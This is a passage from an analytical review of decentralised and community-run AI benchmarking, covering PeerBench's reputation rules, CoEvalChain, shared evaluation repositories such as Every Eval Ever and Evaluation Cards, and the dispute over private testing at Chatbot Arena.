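The author's reputation can therefore add at most 0.6, which it reaches at 200 points. The table compares an author with at least 200 points to a newcomer with none.

| Quality of the test | Weight, author with reputation 200 | Weight, newcomer |
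|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.04 | 0 |

A test of zero quality by the established author weighs 0.6, almost as much as a newcomer's test of quality 1, which weighs 0.7. Suppose these are the only two tests. Model X scores 90% on the established author's test and 60% on the newcomer's, while model Y scores 50% and 80%. X's weighted average is 74% and Y's is 66%, so X ranks first even though Y did better on the only test the reviewers rated above zero.

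Multiplying quality by a reputation factor, instead of adding the two, would prevent this, because a test of zero quality would always have zero weight. Wohnig and colleagues present their formula as an example that could change.

An author's reputation is the sum of the quality ratings of their tests, plus bonuses for credentials. Two hundred tests rated 1 therefore add as much reputation as one hundred rated 2. The credentials include a university email address, a Google Scholar profile and a GitHub profile. Academics and programmers usually have these, but nurses and practising lawyers, whose knowledge is needed for domain-specific tests, may not.

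Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, measured as the Pearson correlation between their ratings and the final quality of the tests they rated. In a hypothetical example, two general reviewers and a pharmacist start with equal reputations and rate four medical tests. The pharmacist notices that the answer key for the first test recommends a dangerous dose.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Resulting reputation |
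|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reviewer 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| General reviewer 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Pharmacist | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Final quality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

The pharmacist agreed with the others on three of the four tests but ends up with about a fifth of their reputation. If the three reviewers disagree in the same way about the next test, its quality score will be 1.7 instead of 1, because the pharmacist's rating now counts for less. PeerBench may also punish or remove reviewers whose reputation stays low.

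A single disagreement would matter less across hundreds of tests. But specialists are most useful where other reviewers miss something, and even experts often disagree, as HealthBench's physicians did.

The rule does expose reviewers who rate at random, and it doesn't penalise those who are consistently strict, because correlation ignores how high the ratings are overall. However, reviewers can see earlier ratings of the same test and can copy them to protect their reputations. PeerBench could reduce both problems by hiding ratings until every reviewer has submitted one and by choosing reviewers from the test's field. It could also reward reviewers whose objections prove correct after a test is published.

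### Immediate or simultaneous testing

PeerBench also needs a rule for when to test models. Wohnig and colleagues say the fairest approach would be to write the tests before any of the models were released, give them to all the models at the same time, and never reuse them.

If authors write a test after a model comes out, they can choose questions that suit it. Suppose two models can each solve half of all problems, but not the same half. A test of only the problems that the first can solve and the second can't would give them 100% and 0%. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, whose makers tuned it against two models, has a milder form of this flaw.

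The platform could test each model as soon as its developer asks. Developers would get quick feedback, but models that arrived at different times would be given different tests. A newer model might also have been trained on questions that were given to the same developer's previous model.

Alternatively, all models could take the same secret test on a fixed date. Scores within a round would be directly comparable, but because no questions carry over, scores from different rounds could be compared only through models that took part in both. Developers would have to wait for the next round, and test authors would have to supply a complete new test each time.

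Wohnig and colleagues plan to run some tests immediately and others on fixed dates, and to label every score with the method used. Their prototype currently prioritises immediate testing, which favours speed over comparability. Fixed dates might suit a domain-specific test better, because a hospital doesn't need a new ranking every day and specialists could write all the questions for one annual round.

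PeerBench still depends heavily on a central server, which checks uploads, schedules tests and reviews, updates reputations, stores the records and publishes the rankings. Whoever runs the server could favour a model or author without writing any questions. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that an existing neutral body such as MLCommons, or a new non-profit foundation, run it. They report no results from the prototype, so it isn't yet known whether the reputation rules work.

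### Many evaluators for the same test

A model's score can change from one run to the next even if the questions stay the same, partly because models choose their words with some randomness. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfiCoEvalChain*, ran several models ten times each on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The scores of a single model had an average standard deviation of 1.67 points, while those of the top ten models on the public leaderboard had a standard deviation of only 0.91. The team's answer is CoEvalChain, in which many evaluators run the same benchmark and a blockchain records their results:

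1. Evaluators deposit tokens, a digital currency. The system selects evaluators with good records, but gives lower priority to those who have taken part often or who closely resemble people already selected.
2. The system divides the benchmark into overlapping parts of similar difficulty, so that several evaluators test each item.
3. Each evaluator runs the model and submits a hash of the score combined with a random number. This fixes the score without revealing it.
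4. When the deadline has passed, the evaluators reveal their scores and random numbers. The system checks them against the hashes.
5. The system finds the median score and divides 100 tokens among the evaluators, with more for those closer to the median.

If an evaluator reports $s_i$ and the median is $M$, the evaluator's share of the tokens is proportional to

$$w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{(s_i-M)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

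Here $\sigma$ is between 1 and 1.5 times the median distance from $M$. Suppose that five evaluators report 70, 71, 72, 73 and 90. The median is 72, and the median distance from it is 1. With $\sigma=1$, the evaluators receive about 6, 26, 43, 26 and 0 tokens. The one who reported 70 receives very little, even though the difference from the median could be due to chance. The one who reported 90 receives nothing, whether the score was invented or came from better settings.

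The scheme relies on evaluators who can't communicate to report the true score because they expect others to do the same. But they may settle on a more obvious figure, such as a score the developer has announced. If that score is 85%, evaluators can report about 85% without running the model, and they will be paid if enough others do the same. The hashes prevent evaluators from copying each other's reports, but they don't stop them from using the announced score.

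Yang and colleagues tested the method on their own computers, with three kinds of graphics processor and varied model settings, and simulated the payments. About 3% of evaluators received almost nothing. The team describes this as successfully detecting outliers, but the test had no real participants, so some of the outliers were presumably honest runs with unusual settings.

They also compared ten rounds of decentralised evaluation with ten central runs. The table gives four of the results.

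| Model and benchmark | Central average | Central standard deviation | Decentralised average | Decentralised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B, GPQA Diamond | 59.8 | 4.25 | 59.4 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HumanEval | 83.6 | 1.92 | 84.1 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-Mini, GSM8K | 84.6 | 0.40 | 84.5 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 54.7 | 3.29 | 43.4 | 0.48 |

Decentralised scores varied less than central ones in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. At least one of these improvements is much smaller than the paper's text suggests. For Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, the text says the standard deviation fell from 0.91 to 0.13, but the ten central scores listed in the paper range from 91.2 to 91.6 and have a standard deviation of 0.16.

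Most of the improvement probably comes from averaging. Each decentralised score is an average of ten results, and averaging ten independent results divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. For Qwen-3-14B on GPQA Diamond, averaging alone would reduce the standard deviation from 4.25 to about 1.3, and the observed value is 0.92.

A later version of the paper describes the central scores as also being averages of ten evaluations, which would make the comparison fair. But the scores are unchanged and look like single runs. All ten central scores for Qwen-2.5-7B on HumanEval correspond to a whole number of problems solved out of 164, which would be very unlikely if they were averages.

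Another of the team's experiments suggests that mixed hardware doesn't reduce the variation. With other settings fixed, Qwen-3-14B's results varied more on a mixture of processors than on a single type, on all three benchmarks they tried. Yang and colleagues reasonably reply that a score that is stable on one type of processor may not hold on another. But a single laboratory could also use several types, and it could average repeated runs without a blockchain. To distinguish two models whose true scores differ by $\Delta$ points, when each run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the paper calculates that each model needs about

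$$n=\frac{2(1.96)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. With HumanEval's 1.67, a one-point difference would take 22 runs per model.

Less variation doesn't make a score more valid. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, the decentralised average for Qwen-3-14B is very stable but 11 points below the central one. The varied settings are a likely reason, since some may suit programming badly. The lower figure might help someone who doesn't know how a model will be set up, but it would lead a company that uses good settings to underestimate the model.

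Repeating a test also can't compensate for having few questions. If a model solves 84% of HumanEval's 164 problems, the estimate of its success rate on similar problems has a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points either way, however many times it repeats the test. Repetition wouldn't fix contamination either, because the evaluators would agree on the inflated score.

Hashes can also be used to keep a model's identity from affecting its marks. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven language models mark other models' answers to 58 questions, first without the answering model's name and then with it. In their proposed system, the judge must lock in a score before learning the name.

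Their evidence that names matter is weak. They emphasise a few large effects, such as the seven extra points one judge gave the Indian model Sarvam M on questions about the trade conflict over computer chips. But across the two full groups of questions, only three of the 36 pairings of judge and model reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about two. Hiding names is still a sensible precaution, although a judge may recognise a model from its style.

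### Which jobs each design shares out

The four designs share out different parts of the work.

| Job | Decentralized Evaluation Protocol | PeerBench | CoEvalChain | MedPerf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the items | Each benchmark's authors | Many authors, subject to review | No change: it uses existing benchmarks | A committee defines the task; hospitals supply and label the cases |
| Holding the items and answers | Each author can keep the answers | Authors and a central server, until publication | No change: the benchmarks are public | Each hospital |
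| Running the models | Each user | Authors, on the server's schedule | Many evaluators | Each hospital |
| Reporting the results | Each user | A central server | Evaluators, on a shared ledger | A central server, with each hospital's approval |
| Combining the results | Each user | A central server, by formula | A fixed rule | A central server, under the committee's policy |

The Decentralized Evaluation Protocol is the most decentralised of these prototypes, but it does little to control what users report. A user who tests five models can publish only the flattering results. PeerBench and CoEvalChain make it harder to change results, but both reward agreement, which is a poor measure of quality when only a few people understand the subject. In PeerBench, the ranking of two models can also change when tests enter or leave the pool, because its overall score averages tests that may rank the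 models differently.

MedPerf is the best prototype for professions with confidential data to follow, as long as the members can agree on a task and how to label the data for it. A group of law firms, for example, could use the same approach to test models on their own contracts. Its main weakness is that members can withhold bad results, but borrowing from CoEvalChain could reduce this problem. If each firm had to submit a hash of its scores before learning anyone else's, the others would at least know that a result existed and could ask why the firm had not published it.

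## Public repositories that pool results from many evaluators

All four prototypes require evaluators to agree on a procedure before testing. But most published results come from people who made no such agreement and report scores in different formats across papers, blog posts and leaderboards. Three projects from 2026 try to make these results readable side by side. Every Eval Ever stores them in a common format, Community Evals displays them on Hugging Face next to the models, and Evaluation Cards shows what is missing.

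### What a record contains

Members of the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026, and Batzner and colleagues described it in a paper that June. Each record covers one run of one model and has five blocks.

| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a run or from a published document |
| Model | The model's name and developer, and the online service or local software that ran it |
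| Settings | How the model generated its answers, including the maximum length and the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is |
| Metric | The score, its possible range, its uncertainty and whether higher is better |
| Items (optional) | The prompt, answer and mark for each question |

Whether a higher score is better depends on the test. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most programming tests.

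*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real record of a test that the software company Writer ran on 18 April 2026. Writer tested Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model it did not develop, on GPQA Diamond using version 0.3.0 of its own harness. The model's accuracy was 0.843, which corresponds to 167 correct answers out of 198.

The record also shows that Writer took the questions from a copy on Hugging Face and not from the original dataset, so anyone who gets a different score can check whether the two sets of questions match.

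Few fields are compulsory, because a strict format would exclude most existing results. Contributors leave out settings they don't know instead of guessing a default. Software converts results from three common harnesses and many leaderboards to the format, and checks each new record for formatting errors. The format also accepts scores from private tests, so a hospital could publish a model's score on the hospital's own questions without releasing the questions.

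### Keeping both scores for Llama-65b

Every Eval Ever has separate records for Llama-65b's two MMLU scores, 63.7 from HELM and 48.8 from EleutherAI's harness. Each record names the harness, so readers can see why the scores differ. If someone submits a third score without naming a harness, the software accepts it with a warning, and researchers who need to know the harness can filter the record out.

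Batzner and colleagues don't try to decide which of two valid runs is correct. The figures Hugging Face published in 2023 rule out a simple correction that would convert one harness's scores into the other's.

| Model | HELM | EleutherAI's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-65b | 63.7 | 48.8 | −14.9 |
| Llama-30b | 58.3 | 45.7 | −12.6 |
| Falcon-40b | 57.1 | 52.7 | −4.4 |
| Llama-7b | 33.9 | 34.2 | +0.3 |
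| Falcon-7b | 27.8 | 35.0 | +7.2 |

The version of EleutherAI's harness available at the time scored the strongest models lower than HELM did and some of the weakest models higher. Adding a fixed number of points to every harness score would therefore bring some models closer to their HELM scores and move others further away.

Hugging Face also considered making the harness with the highest average scores the standard, since it might best show what models can do. That would have favoured the original MMLU code, which compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. But limiting the choice to four letters may help weak models too much, and commercial services don't always reveal the probabilities.

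Contributors can't change a record once the repository has accepted it, because other people may already have used it in their research. To correct a mistake, they add a new record and link it to the old one. If the original data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted but don't delete it.

The maintainers also have a plan for disputes. If, for example, a leaderboard tests an agent with an outdated harness and the agent's developers object, they would keep the record, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new one. No one had contested a record when the paper came out, so this plan was untested.

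If a repository keeps every result, analysts have to decide which records to combine before taking a simple average. Otherwise, a model with three records for the same test would count three times.

### What the pool contains and lacks

By May 2026, the repository held about 230,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 formats. The model and benchmark totals are too high because some models and benchmarks are counted under several names. For instance, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" have separate entries with about 600 results each. "Human" is also listed as a model. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* acknowledges that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones.

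The next table shows how often results include certain details. Batzner and colleagues calculated the percentage for each of the 31 formats, then averaged those percentages.

| Detail | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Standard name for the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
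| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |

This method gives a format with a hundred results as much weight as one with a hundred thousand. If all results count equally, the inference platform is missing or marked as unknown in more than 98% of them. The two figures differ so much because about 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and almost none of those name a platform.

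IBM Research presents these gaps as omissions by model providers. But most of the results come from research papers, and researchers often test models they didn't develop. Some settings may also be in a paper's appendix but not in the table someone copied the score from.

It is hard to find out why two scores differ when evaluators don't report their settings. Mai and Liang describe a case in which Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model, while outside researchers got 65.2%, even though both used five solved examples. They point out that many developers publish too little about their prompts for outsiders to recreate the test.

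The gaps also reduce the money the repository can save. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all its tests with a mid-priced model would cost about $220,000, assuming 1,000 short questions per test and adding 60% for a language model to mark the answers. The total ranges from $4,000 with a very cheap model and no marker to $370,000 with an expensive model. But researchers save this money only if they can use the stored results, and a study of how temperature affects scores could use few of them.

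### One name for different measurements

Researchers who compress models to make them cheaper to run often use perplexity to check how much worse the compressed version is. If $L$ is the model's total prediction error on a text, its perplexity can be

$$e^{L/N_{\text{tokens}}}\quad\text{or}\quad e^{L/N_{\text{words}}},$$

depending on whether the software divides by the number of tokens or the number of words. Batzner and colleagues calculated both for two models on the same text.

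| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

Suppose one paper reports a perplexity of 8.79 for the original Llama model and another reports 6.5 for a compressed version. Lower is better, so compression seems to have improved the model. But if the 6.5 is per token, it should be compared with the original model's per-token perplexity, 5.47, and compression made the model worse.

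A reader who knows the token and word counts can convert one figure into the other. The two Llama figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word, and raising 5.47 to the power of 1.28 gives about 8.8.

Tests of agents have a similar problem that no calculation can fix. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. The repository includes results for two older Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results.

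| Model | With the Claude Code scaffold | With the CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |

Opus 4.5 is far ahead with one scaffold and behind with the other. A leaderboard that listed only the models' names could rank either model first. Scaffolds can also affect cost without affecting accuracy. On another test, CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with each of two scaffolds, but running all the tasks cost $111 with one and $166 with the other.

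### Repeating HELM's tests

To test how well public results can be reproduced, Batzner and colleagues reran three small models from 2023 on 14 of HELM's benchmarks. For each of the 42 pairs of model and benchmark, they compared their results with HELM's official ones item by item. They matched items by a hash of the prompt and the correct answer, so a match meant that both runs had used the same question.

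Three comparisons failed completely, all on a benchmark in which models decide whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but the items themselves were all different. HELM picks its items at random from a table, using a fixed starting number so that everyone gets the same selection. A newer version of a common data-processing library put the table's rows in a different order, so the same procedure picked different items. If the team had matched items by their numbers, they would have compared answers to different questions.

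The largest disagreement in the other 39 comparisons involved the model Pythia on a test of logical reasoning. Pythia scored zero in the official run because every answer was blank. Each answer began with a line break, and HELM's settings ended the output there. The official run appears to have used a commercial service, Together AI, whereas the team reran the model on its own computers. In the rerun, the answers weren't blank and some were correct.

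On WikiFact, which tests factual knowledge, the marks agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The temperature was 1, so a model could answer the same question differently in each run. If a model has a probability $p$ of getting an item right, the probability that two runs give it the same mark is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

When $p$ is 4%, this is 92%, so agreement of 92% may reflect only that the model is almost always wrong or almost always right. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the official files contained one answer per question and the rerun had five.

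Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the team couldn't determine their cause. The common format helped reveal the mismatches, but explaining the blank answers and the different shop listings required HELM's original files or software. Finding the cause would be harder with current commercial models, because outsiders usually can't see how the provider runs them.

### Hugging Face's Community Evals

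Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced the second project in February with a shortlist of four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA.

To register a benchmark, a dataset's owner adds a file that describes the task and how to run it, written in the format of Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the site checks the file automatically, but during the trial period the company must also add the dataset to an approved list. The dataset's page then displays a leaderboard of scores from across the site.

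The scores are in small files stored with each model. Each file must include the benchmark, task and score. The date, source and notes about the settings are optional, so an entry could consist of only "GPQA Diamond, 0.412".

Anyone can propose a score for any model through a pull request. The site displays it as a community result without waiting for approval from the model's developer, but the developer can close the request or hide the result. Developers could use this to hide bad scores, much as hospitals can withhold results in MedPerf. The site's version history records who changed a file and when, which makes this easier to notice.

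According to Hugging Face's documentation, a score gets a "verified" badge if its file contains a valid code from a run on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect. The badge is good evidence that the run took place and that nobody invented the score. Hugging Face's announcement presents it as proof that the result can be reproduced, which the documentation doesn't support. The badge doesn't rule out contamination, and the HELM reruns show that a score can change when the same test runs on different software.

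Every Eval Ever also has a "verified" mark, but this one confirms who submitted a score, not how they obtained it. An organisation gets the mark by submitting results through its own Hugging Face account.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that connects the two projects by copying scores from Every Eval Ever to the models' Hugging Face pages, with links back to the full records. Before submitting, the tool checks whether the page already has a different score for the same task and asks the user to review the results. It skips models that have no page on Hugging Face. Many commercial models have none, so Community Evals has nowhere to store their scores, which is a serious limitation.

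Little evidence is available on how many people use the system. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) found a limited but largely positive response on social media just after launch. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* shows that the list of benchmarks has grown to include SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but neither the announcement nor the documentation gives the number of scores that people have submitted or Hugging Face has verified.

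### The four signals of Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues chose what to include by reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing 12 people who work on AI evaluation or policy. The site assesses results using four signals, which the paper applies to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

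| Signal | What it checks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and maximum answer length, plus further details for agents | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one required detail |
| Completeness | How many of 28 documentation fields have an entry | The median benchmark has 10.7% |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and which risks relate to the benchmark | Only one party reported results for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |
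| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | Scores differed by more than this in 94 of the 181 groups with results from several organisations |

Developers document their own tests even less than outsiders do. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both a developer and an independent evaluator. On average, the independent evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported none.

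The reproducibility signal is a rough guide. It can miss problems. For example, it would miss Pythia's blank answers because HELM had specified both the temperature and the maximum length. It can also raise a false alarm for the original MMLU code, where neither setting affects the score because the model doesn't generate any text.

The median completeness score is only 10.7%, or 3 of 28 fields filled in, mostly because many benchmarks don't have a description yet. Much of the information comes from these descriptions, which a language model compiles from papers and dataset pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description averaged 93% completeness and those without averaged 11%. Benchmarks without a description may still be well documented elsewhere by their makers.

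A well-documented benchmark can still have poorly documented results. MMLU-Pro has entries in 26 of the 28 documentation fields, but 98% of its 5,079 results lack the temperature or maximum length.

For comparability, the site takes the highest and lowest scores, $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$, and the ends of the metric's scale, $m_{\max}$ and $m_{\min}$. It flags the scores if

$$\frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}}>0.05.$$

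The rule would flag Llama-65b's two MMLU scores, which are 14.9 points apart, but not Falcon-40b's, which are 4.4 points apart. Yet a few points can change which model comes first. The rule would also flag two scores on a 50-question test if only three answers differed, which could easily happen by chance. A better rule would account for the number of questions.

The 181 groups also aren't a random sample. Organisations are more likely to test the same model if it is popular, so the finding that about half of these groups disagree may not apply to other models.

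Some of the disagreements may come from errors in matching names. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names, and found that their software had correctly identified 98.3% of the models, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. In one disagreement they cite, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to the evaluator Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores may belong to different models.

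Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. A buyer who saw only the lowest score could reach a very different conclusion about the model from one who saw only the highest.

The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* says the site will never silently merge scores from developers and independent evaluators. But the coalition's *Evaluation Cards* guide says that when a model has several scores on a benchmark, the summary view shows their median. For Llama-65b's two MMLU scores, the median would be 56.25%, which neither harness produced. The researcher view lists the individual scores, so it is better for comparing models.

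### From readable scores to comparable ones

A common format alone makes two scores comparable only when a calculation can correct for the difference between them, as with perplexity. A different harness or scaffold can change the models' answers or how they are marked, so someone has to rerun the models under the same conditions. The records still show which comparisons to avoid and which tests to repeat.

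Pooled results could also help connect general and domain-specific benchmarks. The repository includes more than 8,000 results from Vals AI, the company behind the ContractLaw test, and over 900 from a benchmark on Japanese finance. Researchers can search it for models tested on both a broad benchmark and a narrow one, the overlap that item response theory requires.

Good records also can't make a test valid. Hugging Face similarly acknowledges that it doesn't expect Community Evals to solve saturation or close the gap between benchmarks and real-world performance.

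Neither Every Eval Ever nor Evaluation Cards can force developers to disclose their settings, but large customers have more influence. A hospital group, for example, could reject any score that a supplier quotes without a complete record, including the model's answers to individual questions. It could then check the marking and repeat part of the test before buying.

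## Observation and simulation of which benchmarks a field comes to share

A repository can store every result, but people still choose which tests to run and which scores to quote. If most people choose the same few tests, those tests become hubs. The organisations behind the hubs then have much of the influence of a central evaluator, even though anyone can publish an alternative.

### Who makes the models and who makes the benchmarks

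In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) looked for hubs in two public lists. They took 418 models released between January 2018 and February 2025 from Stanford's Foundation-Model Ecosystem Graph. Evidently AI's registry listed 248 benchmarks in June 2025, of which 134 had a public paper, code and data under an open licence.

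For models, the team counted releases. For benchmarks, they calculated a score called authority. If a benchmark has $c$ citations and $s$ stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub), its authority is

$$a=\log(1+c)+0.25\log(1+s).$$

They then divided each benchmark's authority equally among its authors' institutions.

| | Models, by number of releases | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest organisation | 17% | 31% of authority |
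| Leading group | Top eight: about 52% | Top three: about 49% of authority |
| United States, China and United Kingdom | 87% of releases with a known location | 83% of benchmarks |

Cebrian and colleagues conclude that model making has spread out while influence over benchmarks remains concentrated. The first two rows support this, but they compare the output of models with the influence of benchmarks. A model that nobody uses counts as one release, just as GPT-4 does. If the team had weighted models by use, model making might have looked equally concentrated. The third row, whose entry for models comes from the paper's own country table, shows no contrast.

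Two of the paper's figures also conflict. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, so it is 1 when one institution has everything and close to 0 when many institutions have small shares. A share of 31% alone contributes 0.096 to the index, yet the paper gives an HHI of 0.042 for institutions.

The affiliations are also uncertain, because the team used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify where each author worked in the year of the paper. For obscure researchers, the model may have wrongly named famous institutions, which would exaggerate the concentration.

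The team also mapped the links between benchmarks, authors and institutions. BIG-bench had the most links of any benchmark, and LegalBench came fifth. Each author adds a link, so a benchmark looks more like a hub when its organisers share the writing among more people. LegalBench, for example, has about 41 links and 40 authors. A high link count therefore doesn't mean that a few people control the benchmark.

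The data show that the number of people writing benchmarks grew from about 40 in 2016 to more than 600 in 2022, and that a small group of institutions took part in much of the work. They show no statistically clear trend in concentration. The registry lists only public benchmarks, so it can't be used to count the private tests that hospitals and companies use.

### A simulation of how hubs form

Cebrian and colleagues also built a simulation to explore what causes concentration. In each run, 10,000 evaluators arrive one at a time. With probability $\gamma$, an evaluator publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise, the evaluator uses an existing benchmark $i$, chosen with a probability proportional to

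$$A_i^{1.5}\,e^{-\beta O_i}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the benchmark's authority and $O_i$ is its "over-fit debt". Both rise by 1 with each use, but $O_i$ falls while evaluators are using other benchmarks. The penalty $\beta$ sets how strongly evaluators avoid overused benchmarks. If two benchmarks have equal debts, the exponent of 1.5 makes the next evaluator 2.8 times as likely to choose the one with twice the authority of the other.

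| Condition | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Almost no new benchmarks | One benchmark gets nearly all the use, whatever the penalty |
| At least one new benchmark per 10,000 evaluators | Concentration collapses, with an HHI below 0.2 |
| A stronger penalty for overused tests | Little change |
| A rapid inflow of new benchmarks | The abstract says this can temporarily make coordination harder, but the simulation section gives no result for it |

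The reported effects of new benchmarks and penalties are hard to reconcile with the simulation's rules. At a rate of one per 10,000 evaluators, a run produces only one new benchmark on average. With $n$ benchmarks, the HHI can't be lower than $1/n$, so a value below 0.2 requires at least six. The paper doesn't say how many benchmarks a run starts with.

Suppose also that there is no penalty and that a new benchmark starts with an authority of 1. If an established benchmark has an authority of 1,000, there is about one chance in 32,000 that the next evaluator will choose the new one. Adding new benchmarks would therefore do little on its own to break up a hub. With the strongest penalty in the simulation, $\beta=0.05$, the established benchmark would lose its advantage over the unused new one after about 210 uses in a row. Under these rules, the penalty should have a large effect, contrary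 to the paper's conclusion. The code is public, so other researchers could investigate the discrepancy.

The simulation also gives every evaluator the same needs, so it can't show whether doctors and lawyers would settle on separate hubs, which might be a good outcome for domain-specific testing. The real field already has plenty of new tests, but most lack users.

### Many tests but few model makers

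Every Eval Ever, the repository of pooled results, offers more direct evidence because it records which tests people ran. Batzner and colleagues found that the 25 most common benchmarks account for barely a quarter of the results, with the rest spread across thousands of others. The 25 most common models also account for only about a quarter, but five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems, excluding human scores.

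This is almost the reverse of the contrast Cebrian and colleagues describe, in which many tests are in use but attention is concentrated on a few model makers. However, the repository contains the results that were easiest to collect, not a random sample, and its duplicate names make the tails look longer than they are.

One advantage of testers concentrating on a few models is that those models can link separate tests. This concentration is less helpful to a hospital that wants to run a small open model on its own computers, because fewer people will have tested that model.

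### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented hub is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The public writes the prompts and judges the answers, while one organisation chooses the models, runs them and calculates the ranking. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula as ONEBench's method when there are only two competitors.

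Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

The best of several noisy scores is too high on average. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models will appear about 20 points better than it is. Singh and colleagues tested this on the site with two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

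Arena replied that the two scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from this error.

Arena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, although they give about 50 points for 20 versions elsewhere in their paper. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead means winning about 52%.

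Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a model's score combines 3,000 private votes with 27,000 later ones, a 20-point bias shrinks to about 2 points. But new votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. A developer who tests 27 different versions can also find the one that Arena's voters like best, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models. But the version the public prefers may not be the most accurate one for a hospital.

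### Unequal access to the votes

Developers whose models take part also receive users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the developers of 83 models with public weights had together received 29.7%. The most heavily used Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for models from Reka, a small company.

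To test how much such data helps, the team trained a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share from Arena from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a language model, so the gain might not carry over to the live site. The experiment is still good evidence that access to a hub's questions can help a developer's model do better on similar questions.

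Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which makes competing models and had submitted several to the site. Arena, which was defending its own product, said that any developer could test private versions, subject to capacity, and that it had tested nine such versions for Cohere in 2025.

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of autumn 2026.

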